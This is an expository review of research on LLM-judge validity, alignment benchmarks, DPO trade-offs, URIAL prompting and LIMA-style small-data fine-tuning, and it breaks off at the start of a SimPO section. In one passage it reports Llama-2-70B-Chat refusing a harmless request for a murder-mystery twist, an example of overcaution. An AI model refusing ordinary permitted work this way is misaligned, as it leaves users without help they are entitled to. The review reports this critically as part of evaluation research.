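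More elaborate reliability statistics have a similar limitation. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examined KR-20, a coefficient psychologists use to measure how consistently a test's items rank the people who take it. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short answers against checklists of ten points. Its verdicts gave a KR-20 of 0.5223, and a perfect judge's would have given 0.5231. The low value came almost entirely from the answers, but someone who saw only the 0.52 might have blamed the judge. In simulations with Claude's error rate held fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

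Zhu could measure the judge's error rates only because the correct verdicts were known. Claude, the judge, gave credit for a missing point 10.4% of the time but overlooked an included point only 0.1% of the time. Without correct verdicts, researchers can still reword the judge's prompt and see how many of its decisions change.

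## Whether the scores track accuracy, instruction following and safety

Researchers often treat a higher score from a model judge as evidence that a training method made answers more accurate, safer or more faithful to instructions. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) found such claims in the abstracts of papers that reported little besides these scores. By its count, 8 of 19 papers on training methods and datasets relied only on model judges.

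### Convergent and discriminant validity

A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it is distinct from measures of different things. Campbell and Fiske devised a table of correlations for testing both at once. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics paper, summarizes their rules. Two methods of measuring the same trait should give strongly correlated scores, and that correlation should be higher than the one between two different traits measured by the same method. For example, a judge's marks for accuracy should correlate more with results on exams with known answers than with the same judge's marks for style.

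Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) say in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that most early research on model judges tested only convergent validity, by checking agreement with human ratings. They object that the human ratings may not be valid either, and that judges and people often received different instructions. In SummEval, a popular set of human-rated news summaries, people rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later studies had judges rate fluency from 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one study gave no definition of it. A high correlation between such ratings doesn't show that both measure fluency.

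Surface features alone can also predict many human votes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple predictor on features of MT-Bench answers such as length, punctuation and formatting, and it matched 67.4% of human votes on pairs left out of its training. GPT-4's 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench is therefore less impressive than a comparison with chance suggests. The predictor's success doesn't prove that people vote on surface features, because six models of very different strength wrote the answers and these features may reveal which model wrote each one.

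Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues compared the scores of eight leading models on four benchmarks. HELM and LiveBench use questions with known answers, while Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena measure preferences.

| Benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| HELM and LiveBench | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
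| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

Benchmarks correlate most strongly with others of the same kind. Whether the low correlations between different kinds are a problem depends on what the scores are meant to show. Arena-Hard's 0.40 correlation with HELM is a weakness if a high Arena-Hard score is supposed to mean that a model is more accurate, but a strength if Arena-Hard is supposed to measure which answers users like, because the benchmark then separates users' preferences from models' knowledge.

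Eight models are also too few to estimate the correlations precisely. The usual approximation gives 95% intervals of about −0.4 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.40 and about 0.2 to 1.0 for the correlation of 0.81. The pattern is plausible, but this table alone is weak evidence for it.

### High correlations between very unequal models

Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a much higher correlation with Chatbot Arena, 0.98 across 38 models. This is still weak evidence that the benchmark can correctly rank two alignment methods a few points apart. Suppose its scores were always six points too high or too low. They could still correlate strongly with true quality across models that differ widely, but they could put two similar methods in the wrong order.

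| | True quality | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Finished model 2 | 25 | 19 |
| Finished model 3 | 45 | 51 |
| Finished model 4 | 65 | 59 |
| Finished model 5 | 85 | 91 |
| Model 3 retrained with method A | 44 | 50 |
| Model 3 retrained with method B | 46 | 40 |
| Model 3 retrained with method C | 48 | 42 |

The benchmark ranks the five finished models correctly, with a correlation of 0.98 between quality and score, but it ranks the worst of the three methods first. The errors are the same size in both groups, but the finished models are 20 points apart and the methods only 2, a problem statisticians call *restriction of range*. If each error were independently as likely to raise a score as to lower it, the benchmark would never reverse two neighboring finished models, but it would reverse methods A and B one time in four.

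The example is somewhat pessimistic because two methods applied to the same model may share errors that cancel out when the methods are compared. Errors that depend on length, tone or formatting are less likely to cancel.

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured the effect with real judges. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the systems rather than from the prompts, the judges or chance. One of the prompt sets contained only prompts on which a few systems had scored very differently in an earlier test.

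| Prompts | All systems | Ten frontier models only |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to separate systems | 16.6% | 1.9% |
| Arena-Hard | 19.2% | 15.7% |
| MT-Bench | 4.5% | 2.8% |

The prompts chosen to separate systems lost most of their ability to do so when the range narrowed, while Arena-Hard's prompts kept most of theirs. Arena-Hard's figures are rough because they come from only 17 of its 500 prompts. A single judge would get the order of neighboring systems in the top ten wrong 45% to 49% of the time. These neighbors were only about 0.01 points apart on average, so few users would care which came first.

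Anand collected 17 published improvements on MT-Bench. The median was equivalent to about 0.3 points on the benchmark's scale from 1 to 10, and all 17 were smaller than the smallest gap that one of Anand's judges could reliably detect with 80 questions, which was about 1 point. This threshold is probably somewhat too high, because Anand used a cruder scoring prompt than MT-Bench's own. It also counts disagreement between judges as error, which matters if a researcher claims that a new method gives better answers, but not if the claim is only that GPT-4 prefers the method.

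Adding judges and prompts makes scores more repeatable but doesn't necessarily make them more valid. When Anand increased the number of judges from one to nine and the number of SummEval articles from 10 to 50, a reliability coefficient rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with expert ratings rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. The last few increases in data hardly changed the correlation.

### Style marks and the overall verdict

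To find out what drives a judge's verdict, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues rewrote Arena-Hard's judging prompt so that the judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. They then measured how closely the models' scores on each criterion correlated with their overall scores, and averaged the correlations across four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

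| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues conclude that judges give style far more weight than they were instructed to. The correlations alone don't establish this, because the same judge gave all the marks in a single reply. Its general impression of an answer could have determined the style mark, rather than style determining the overall verdict. Style was the last criterion before the overall verdict and was vaguely defined, covering varied vocabulary, creativity and a friendly tone, so a general impression could easily have influenced it.

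The range of models is a problem here too. It ran from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4. Correctness correlated with overall quality at 0.881, but almost any sensible criterion would correlate with it across such a range.

The same paper also applied factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden factors behind correlated scores, to 12,000 individual judgments by GPT-4o, and the results support a different conclusion. Correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81. GPT-4o apparently had trouble telling the three apart, which is a failure of discriminant validity but not evidence that style beat correctness when the two conflicted. Safety was nearly independent of everything else, perhaps because few Arena-Hard prompts raise a safety question.

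In a follow-up, *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested four cheaper or open judges with the same five criteria and found rank correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria. They also had a judge score one criterion at a time. The scores changed a lot but the ranking of the models stayed the same, so putting all the criteria in one prompt doesn't fully explain the result.

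They also tried to predict each overall verdict from the judge's own five marks. The marks left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o mini and about 90% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with its reasoning turned off. These results are compatible with the near-perfect correlation for style, because that correlation used each model's score over hundreds of prompts, and averaging cancels much of the randomness in single verdicts. A judge's written criteria can therefore be a poor guide to how it decides an individual comparison, even when its average scores look orderly.

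### Editing the answers

Deliberately changing answers is a better test than correlating scores, because the researchers know what changed. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues took a Llama 3 8B model's Arena-Hard answers, altered all of them in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. The model had been trained with SFT on Magpie, a large synthetic instruction dataset, and then with DPO.

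| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Shortened as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalized sarcasm much more than wrong facts. The losses are relative, so a score of 50 would fall to 2 with the sarcasm and to 43.5 with the wrong facts.

But the edits differ greatly in size. In one example, the user asks about building a chatbot that answers questions from CSV and PDF files, and the model replies with a long plan. The factual edit reverses one line, so the plan recommends *not* putting the data into a consistent format. The sarcastic edit mocks the user in almost every line. Many people would also prefer a polite plan with one bad line to one that mocks them throughout. The shortened answers are hard to interpret as well. The editing prompt asked for helpful tips and code comments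 to be removed, so the answers lost useful content along with padding. The experiment would be more convincing if the researchers had also inserted two, five and ten errors per answer, to see how many it takes to lower the score as much as the sarcasm does.

Signs of authority do not always raise a model's score. When the researchers added genuine references to another model's answers, that model's score fell by almost half, and the judge often called the references unnecessary.

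Chen and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal edits by changing only a few words. They gave seven judges sentences from scientific work and asked how far each claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits changed what the sentence claimed. For example, "may improve performance in this basin" could be widened to cover all basins, or made more certain by removing "may". Other edits changed only the formatting, word order or formality. Three people labeled every pair without knowing which sentence was the edit, and the test included only edits that most of them read as intended.

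A good judge should change its verdict after a meaningful edit and keep it after a harmless one. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the meaningful edits, and Llama 4 Scout detected 9%. All seven judges detected wider scope more often (38% on average) than greater certainty (26%). They most often missed the removal of a hedge such as "may".

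Tests of position or length bias can't reveal this weakness, because a judge that gave the same verdict to everything would pass them. If an alignment method teaches a model to stop hedging without adding to its knowledge, judges like these will often miss the change.

The exact figures depend on the setup. The researchers turned each judge's grades into verdicts using a cutoff that kept at least 90% of verdicts unchanged after harmless edits. A looser cutoff would catch more real changes but also raise more false alarms. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, and the task covered only one quality in single sentences. Stronger judges comparing whole answers might do better.

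Model judges may be more dependable when they assess only accuracy. In a task of this kind, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the judge's design rarely affected its accuracy, and they consider model judges broadly trustworthy in aggregate. Judging for a win rate is harder because the judge has to weigh accuracy together with the response's other qualities.

### SOS-Bench and the effect of DPO

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues also built SOS-Bench, short for Substance Outweighs Style, from 19 existing benchmarks whose questions have known answers. They divided its 152,380 questions into three groups:

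- World knowledge has 22,550 questions. More than half come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the rest include reasoning, mathematics and coding.
- Instruction following has 740 questions, 540 of them from IFEval.
- Safety has 129,090 questions on social bias, toxic language, harmful requests and related problems.

They then compared three Llama 3 8B models before and after DPO. Each had gone through SFT on a different instruction dataset, and all three used UltraFeedback for DPO.

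| SFT dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

DPO raised every model's Arena-Hard score and lowered its world knowledge score. The Magpie model gained 22.8 points on Arena-Hard and became clearly safer, but lost 1.8 points on world knowledge. A reader could not infer the changes in safety and world knowledge from the Arena-Hard scores alone. The instruction-following scores are uncertain by about 3.5 points each way, so they don't show whether DPO helped or hurt instruction following.

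The model fine-tuned on Tulu had the highest score in all three SOS-Bench groups and the lowest on Arena-Hard, both before and after DPO. Someone choosing an SFT dataset by Arena-Hard would have picked Magpie, whose model scored lowest of the three on instruction following.

Preference leakage may explain part of the Arena-Hard gains, since GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback and GPT-4 Turbo judged Arena-Hard.

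The UltraChat figures need some caution because the paper reports them inconsistently. Another table gives that model an Arena-Hard score of 4.4 before DPO instead of 9.2, and a safety score of 46.8 after DPO instead of 48.5. By those figures, safety fell by 1.1 points after DPO. The same table compares DPO with four related methods on the UltraChat model. Of the five, IPO had the highest Arena-Hard score (15.7) but the lowest scores for world knowledge and instruction following. ORPO scored highest on those two measures but lowest on safety. The differences in instruction following are again small compared with the uncertainty.

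It's also uncertain whether DPO made the models forget anything. World knowledge fell by only one or two points, and the program that checked answers against a key may have missed some correct ones if DPO made the models chattier. Such tests can be very sensitive to format. When the researchers gave one SFT model the wrong chat template (the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's), its LiveBench average fell from 22.8 to 12.5. Changing the sampling settings shifted another model's average by about 3 points.

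At the SFT stage, models trained on larger datasets tended to score higher in all three SOS-Bench groups, especially instruction following. Dataset size predicted these scores better than how the examples were selected. Arena-Hard scores did not follow this trend. Variety also mattered. A model trained on 400,000 mathematics examples from the MetaMath dataset scored 3.3% on mathematics, while one trained on four million mixed examples scored 10.7%. These were existing datasets from different sources, so size was not the only difference. The trend with size also appeared with Mistral 7B, though more weakly.

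### A disputed definition of alignment

The paper's title and conclusions depend on how Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues define alignment. They use three common goals for assistants, judging helpfulness by scores on instruction-following tests, honesty by scores on world-knowledge tests, and harmlessness by scores on safety tests. One model counts as better aligned than another only if it scores higher on all three.

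Treating knowledge as honesty is the weakest part of the scoring. A model that knows little but admits it is more honest than one that knows a lot and makes up the rest, yet it would score lower. The researchers argue correctly that a model can't tell the truth without knowing it, but a model can also know the truth and still mislead. The safety group has a similar problem because it includes WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and counts wrong answers as safe. A model can therefore raise its safety score slightly by losing knowledge of biology.

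Requiring a win on all three goals also leaves many comparisons undecided. After DPO, the Magpie model was safer but less knowledgeable, so by this definition it was neither better nor worse aligned than before. That may be reasonable, since DPO involved a trade-off. Even so, the Arena-Hard gain shows that the judge preferred the new answers, and users might too.

Replacing the judge with an answer key doesn't guarantee validity either. *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts, found problems in the choice of tasks and scoring that undermine the conclusions people draw from the benchmarks. The SOS-Bench results are good evidence that Arena-Hard scores can rise without gains in knowledge, but weaker evidence about which model is better overall.

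### Scoring each quality separately

A judge can also mark each quality separately instead of choosing a winner. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) did this for LLaMA 7B models trained with SFT, PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, starting from AlpacaFarm's SFT recipe. KTO learns from answers labeled simply good or bad, and ORPO combines SFT and preference training in one step. Llama 3.1 70B judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer on factuality, conciseness and safety. It also judged proactivity, defined as offering a safe alternative when refusing a harmful request.

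No method did best on every quality. On prompts unlike the training data, DPO and KTO did best on factuality, while PPO and DPO did best on safety and ORPO did worst. A single win rate would have hidden these trade-offs.

The judge's agreement with experts on 1,920 answers was 81% overall, but it varied by criterion, at 98.4% on safety, 84.8% on proactivity, 77.6% on factuality and 63.2% on conciseness. These figures are not corrected for chance, but they suggest that the safety comparison deserves more trust than the one for conciseness.

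Their result for DPO seems to conflict with the loss of world knowledge on SOS-Bench. The two studies used different base models, training data and measures, so both results could be right. Janiak and colleagues defined factuality as accuracy *and completeness*, so a longer answer could score higher without containing fewer errors. Separate scores help only if each covers a single quality. A researcher who claims better accuracy should also test the model on questions with known answers.

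## Prompting against fine-tuning, and small training sets against large ones

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis* that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it the format to use with users. If this is right, a thousand good training examples might be enough to align a model, or even a prompt with no training. Researchers published evidence for both claims in 2023 and evidence against both in 2024, though the later studies used different tests.

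### Three examples in place of training

In December 2023, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* tested the hypothesis token by token. The researchers took answers by Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had aligned with SFT and RLHF, and at each token gave the preceding text to the base model, the version before alignment. The chat model's next token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or part of refusals.

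This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the base model always continues from text the chat model wrote. One different token near the start, such as "sorry", can determine the rest of the answer.

URIAL is meant to supply the missing style through the prompt. Its system prompt specifies safe, well-structured, detailed and engaging answers. Three example exchanges follow: a polite refusal to help torture a friend who stole money, advice for a detective questioning a suspect, and a list of renewable energy sources. The two longer answers open with a greeting, give a numbered list, and end with a summary and an offer of more help. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long.

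On just-eval-instruct, GPT-4 scored answers to the 800 ordinary prompts on five aspects, each from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT scored answers to the 200 safety prompts on a sixth.

| Model | Average | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety | Clarity | Depth | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B with URIAL | 4.33 | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 | 4.81 | 3.88 | 4.65 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (RLHF) | 4.47 | 4.10 | 4.26 | 5.00 | 4.83 | 3.91 | 4.70 |
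| Mistral-7B with URIAL | 4.63 | 4.57 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.89 | 4.18 | 4.74 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (SFT) | 4.44 | 4.36 | 4.29 | 4.75 | 4.87 | 3.89 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70B with URIAL | 4.74 | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.96 | 4.95 | 4.30 | 4.85 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat (RLHF) | 4.67 | 4.50 | 4.54 | 5.00 | 4.92 | 4.28 | 4.75 |

URIAL beat the aligned versions of the two stronger base models but lost to the aligned version of the weakest. The scoring suits URIAL because its system prompt calls for structure, detail and an engaging tone, and clarity, depth and engagement make up half of the average score. Leaving out those three aspects doesn't change the winner in any of the three pairs, so this overlap doesn't fully explain the results. However, an answer's tone may also raise the score the judge gives it for factual accuracy.

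The aligned models also lost points for excessive caution. When asked for a twist for a murder mystery, Llama-2-70B-Chat refused and suggested a scavenger hunt, a response that scored 1 for helpfulness. With URIAL, the base model listed ten twists.

Human judges saw much smaller differences. On a sample of 100 prompts, they rated 71% of the Mistral pairs and 75% of the Llama-2-70B pairs as ties. URIAL won most of the rest, by 20.0% to 8.9% for Mistral and 16.5% to 8.4% for Llama-2-70B. These results support the claim that URIAL is about as good as alignment training more than the claim that it is better.

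### The re-test on MT-Bench

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more base models and compared each with its developer's aligned version on MT-Bench. These are some of the scores, out of 10.

| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, aligned version | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, aligned version |
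|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |

The first three rows are the pairs from the original study. On the first turn of MT-Bench, each pair has the same winner as on just-eval-instruct, so the two benchmarks don't really conflict over single answers from these models. The conclusion changed because MT-Bench has a second turn and because the re-test added newer models.

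The original study gave one example, about making a Bloody Mary, to support its claim that URIAL can hold a conversation. On MT-Bench, URIAL scored below fine-tuning on the second turn with every model. Its prompt contains only single exchanges, and Zhao and colleagues found that adding two-turn examples helped. The best such prompts raised the second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.71 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.55 to 6.31 for Mistral-7B v0.2, closing roughly half of the gap. So some of the deficit comes from URIAL's particular prompt rather than from prompting in general.

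URIAL scored higher on the first turn than the aligned versions of Mistral-7B v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, but it no longer did so with newer versions of those models. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B, the aligned model's first-turn score rose by 0.75 points and URIAL's fell by 0.5. One likely reason is that the developers improved their alignment training. Another is that the URIAL researchers wrote their examples before most of these models existed, and the best examples seem to differ between models. In either case, the result depends on which fine-tuned model URIAL is compared with.

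The mix of skills a benchmark tests also affects the comparison. For Llama-3.1-8B, URIAL came fairly close to the aligned version on humanities questions (9.00 against 9.80) but scored half as much on math (3.25 against 6.50). Math and coding make up a quarter of MT-Bench but less than a tenth of AlpacaEval, the largest source of just-eval-instruct. The URIAL researchers had warned that math and coding may still need training.

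### How much the examples contribute

URIAL's results also depend on how the model picks each token. Its code applies a *repetition penalty*, which makes tokens already in the text less likely, and always picks the most likely token. With these settings and no examples, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on MT-Bench's first turn, against 7.00 with URIAL. The base model did much worse under some other settings, while the aligned version's score barely changed. A comparison that ran the plain base model with unsuitable settings would therefore overstate how much the prompt improved the score.

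Adding examples to the prompt raises scores more on AlpacaEval 2.0. The same model's length-controlled win rate was 2.9% with no examples, 8.2% with URIAL, and 12.5% with three random examples from SkillMix, a synthetic instruction dataset. Preference leakage may have raised the SkillMix score, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote at least some of the dataset's answers and is also AlpacaEval 2.0's judge.

Zhao and colleagues also searched for extra examples that raised the MT-Bench score. Adding three of them to the URIAL prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.81, but its AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate rose only from 7.3% to 8.2%. A prompt with three random SkillMix examples reached 11.6%, so probably much of the gain from the search was specific to MT-Bench. These AlpacaEval 2.0 figures can't be used to compare prompting with fine-tuning, because the researchers ran that benchmark only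 on prompted base models.

The fairest comparison used the same SkillMix examples either in the prompt or as SFT training data. For Mistral-7B v0.2, the two methods had nearly equal first-turn scores up to 50 examples, after which only SFT kept improving. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was ahead with 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best score. SFT did better on the second turn with both models, even though its training examples were also single-turn. Prompting can therefore replace a small SFT run for single answers, but SFT can benefit from many more examples than prompting can.

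### Safety scores in a later test

*Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced PICA, which builds on the finding that alignment mostly affects the start of an answer. PICA keeps the examples in the prompt while the model writes its first ten tokens, then removes them. The model finishes the answer using internal activations saved from the first stage. PICA is about five times as fast as keeping the examples throughout.

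With Llama-2-7B, PICA won 21.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4, while Meta's chat model won 17.5%. On just-eval-instruct, however, PICA averaged 3.59 across six scores and the chat model averaged 4.51. The gap was largest in safety, where PICA scored 2.09 and the chat model scored 5.00. AlpacaEval has no separate safety prompts, so its win rate could not show this weakness.

The safety scores are unstable. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 4.75 in the URIAL study, with ChatGPT as the safety judge, but 2.00 in Liu and colleagues' study, with GPT-4 as the judge. The judge may not be the only difference, since system prompts also affect safety. Replacing 4.75 with 2.00 in the URIAL study's table would lower the model's average from 4.44 to 3.98 and more than triple URIAL's lead.

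### LIMA's thousand examples

The second dispute is about how much SFT data a model needs. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples: 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, 200 they wrote, and 50 from an older dataset. They chose varied prompts but kept the answers in one style. Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. A second group of the researchers wrote 230 of these prompts but had significant contact beforehand with the group that wrote training examples, so the test may resemble the training data more than new users' requests would.

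The crowdworkers judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's on 43% of prompts, Claude's on 46%, Bard's on 58% and Davinci003's on 65%, with all four models as they stood in April 2023. When GPT-4 acted as the judge, it preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time.

LIMA also beat a LLaMA 65B trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, but the two training sets differed in answer length as well as size. LIMA's training answers average 531 tokens and Alpaca's average 51, so Alpaca has 52 times as many examples but only about five times as much answer text.

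A controlled experiment is better evidence. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on filtered Stack Exchange data and had ChatGPT rate the helpfulness of its responses. The ratings stayed flat as the training set grew 16-fold, but filtering the answers for quality and style raised them by half a point on a six-point scale. AlpacaFarm's comparison of SFT on 10,000 and 52,000 examples also found little benefit from the larger set. But both experiments relied on preferences or ratings, and each took its extra data from a single source.

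LIMA had the same weakness as URIAL in conversation, and a few examples helped here too. Adding 30 dialogues to the training set raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1%, although the test covered only ten conversations.

### The thousand longest answers

If careful selection explains LIMA's success, a crude selection rule should do worse. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. Using prompts from five test sets, it compared this model with versions trained on LIMA's data, on all of Alpaca, and on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT rated highest (a method called AlpaGasus).

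| Opponent's training data | GPT-4 as judge: wins, ties, losses (%) | PaLM 2 as judge: wins, ties, losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 46.3, 25.4, 28.3 | 47.0, 26.9, 26.1 |
| AlpaGasus, 1,000 examples | 67.7, 16.5, 15.8 | 71.9, 20.8, 7.3 |
| Alpaca, 52,000 examples | 72.4, 12.4, 15.2 | 78.1, 15.2, 6.7 |

Output length can't explain why the model trained on the longest answers beat LIMA, because the two models' answers averaged 225 and 212 tokens. It could explain the other two wins, since those opponents averaged 100 tokens or fewer. The researchers first tested this by making the opponents write at least 150 tokens per answer. The model trained on the longest answers still won easily, but models forced to write more than they otherwise would may just add filler.

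A second check, with Mistral-7B, used prompts to bring response lengths closer together. With ties counted as half a win, the method's win rate under GPT-4 fell from 76% to 57% against AlpaGasus and from 85% to 67% against Alpaca. The method still won, but much of its original lead came from length or from other features that the prompts changed. People who were told to ignore length preferred the method's responses to full Alpaca's in 71% of 425 judgments. That study did not include LIMA.

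Whether training on the longest answers beats LIMA depends on both the base model and the test. Each cell gives the score for the longest answers first and LIMA's second.

| Test | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B v0.1 | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparisons won, GPT-4 as judge (%) | 46.3, 28.3 | 44.2, 33.9 | 36.2, 44.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) | 3.16, 2.74 | 7.13, 6.76 | 4.80, 5.64 |
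| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 3.96, 3.95 | 5.80, 6.18 | 5.32, 5.18 |

LIMA's data did better with Llama-2-13B in direct comparisons and on AlpacaEval 2.0, but on MT-Bench it did better only with Mistral-7B. Some of these gaps are tiny. The AlpacaEval 2.0 difference for Llama-2-7B, for example, amounts to about three prompts. On four tests with answer keys, LIMA's version of Llama-2-7B averaged 55.9% against 54.1%.

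Style matters even when length hardly changes. ChatGPT rewrote the 1,000 longest answers with better structure and detail. Training on the rewritten answers nearly doubled Llama-2-7B's AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, from 3.16% to 6.00%, although its outputs became slightly shorter. The average on the four answer-key tests also rose, to 56.4%, and more than half of the gain came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The researchers left out the GSM8K math problems because all of their models scored too low on them.

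### Where more data helps

GSM8K is one of the tests on which larger training sets help most clearly. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples for math, coding, instruction following, or questions that need several steps of reasoning. Accuracy $P$ roughly followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

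$$
P \propto D^{1/b}
$$

The constant $b$ differs between models and tasks. If $b$ were 5, ten times as much data would multiply accuracy by $10^{1/5}$, or about 1.6, raising 30% to 48%. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Each curve is also based on only a few dataset sizes, and the pattern was less regular for instruction following than for math.

Their analysis of wrong answers helps explain why LIMA's ratings stayed flat. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. Ratings based mainly on format would therefore improve little after the first 100 examples.

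Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 examples for a specific task. GPT-4o judged the answers using LIMA's judging prompt.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge preferred LIMA data | Judge preferred task data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On GSM8K, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that got far fewer problems right. On the multi-step questions, it agreed with the answer key, so model judges don't always make this mistake. Both training sets had 1,000 examples, so the experiment compares kinds of data rather than amounts. It supports large, varied training sets only indirectly, since an assistant needs many skills and each may require its own examples. The SOS-Bench results fit this, since models trained on larger SFT datasets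 tended to score higher on answer-key tests, though not on Arena-Hard.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) compared prompting and fine-tuning by measuring how much information each adds to a base model. They counted the bits in a program that adapts the model, including any compressed prompt, training examples or new weights. They tested three recent open models on GSM8K, English-to-French translation and IFEval, none of which needs a model judge.

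Among the shortest programs for adapting a model, prompts, including URIAL, gave the best results. Fine-tuning on a subset of examples did better when programs could be longer, and the longest programs stored new weights. Without adaptation, the base models solved at most 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. That is too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so most of the ability must already have been in the base model.

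Higher scores can take far more information. SmolLM3 3B kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself, and its best score was 58.4%. After its developers' full alignment training, the best score was 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore argue that "enough" means little without a target score, which makes the power law compatible with their version of the hypothesis. The developers' training data included GSM8K's training problems, so the 82.8% doesn't cleanly measure what general alignment training adds.

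## Comparing preference optimization methods: DPO, SimPO and their variants

Since 2023, researchers have modified DPO's loss in dozens of ways, usually reporting that the new version beats the original by a few points. SimPO, one of the best-known variants, is a good test case because its developers released their models and other groups have retested the method.

### The usual protocol

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) used a protocol that many later papers follow. For the *base* version, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on UltraChat-200k, a set of about 200,000 conversations, and then ran each preference optimization method on UltraFeedback. For the *instruct* version, they started from a model already trained as an assistant, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose developers have not fully disclosed its training. This model generated five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, a separate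 model scored them, and the best and worst became a preference pair.

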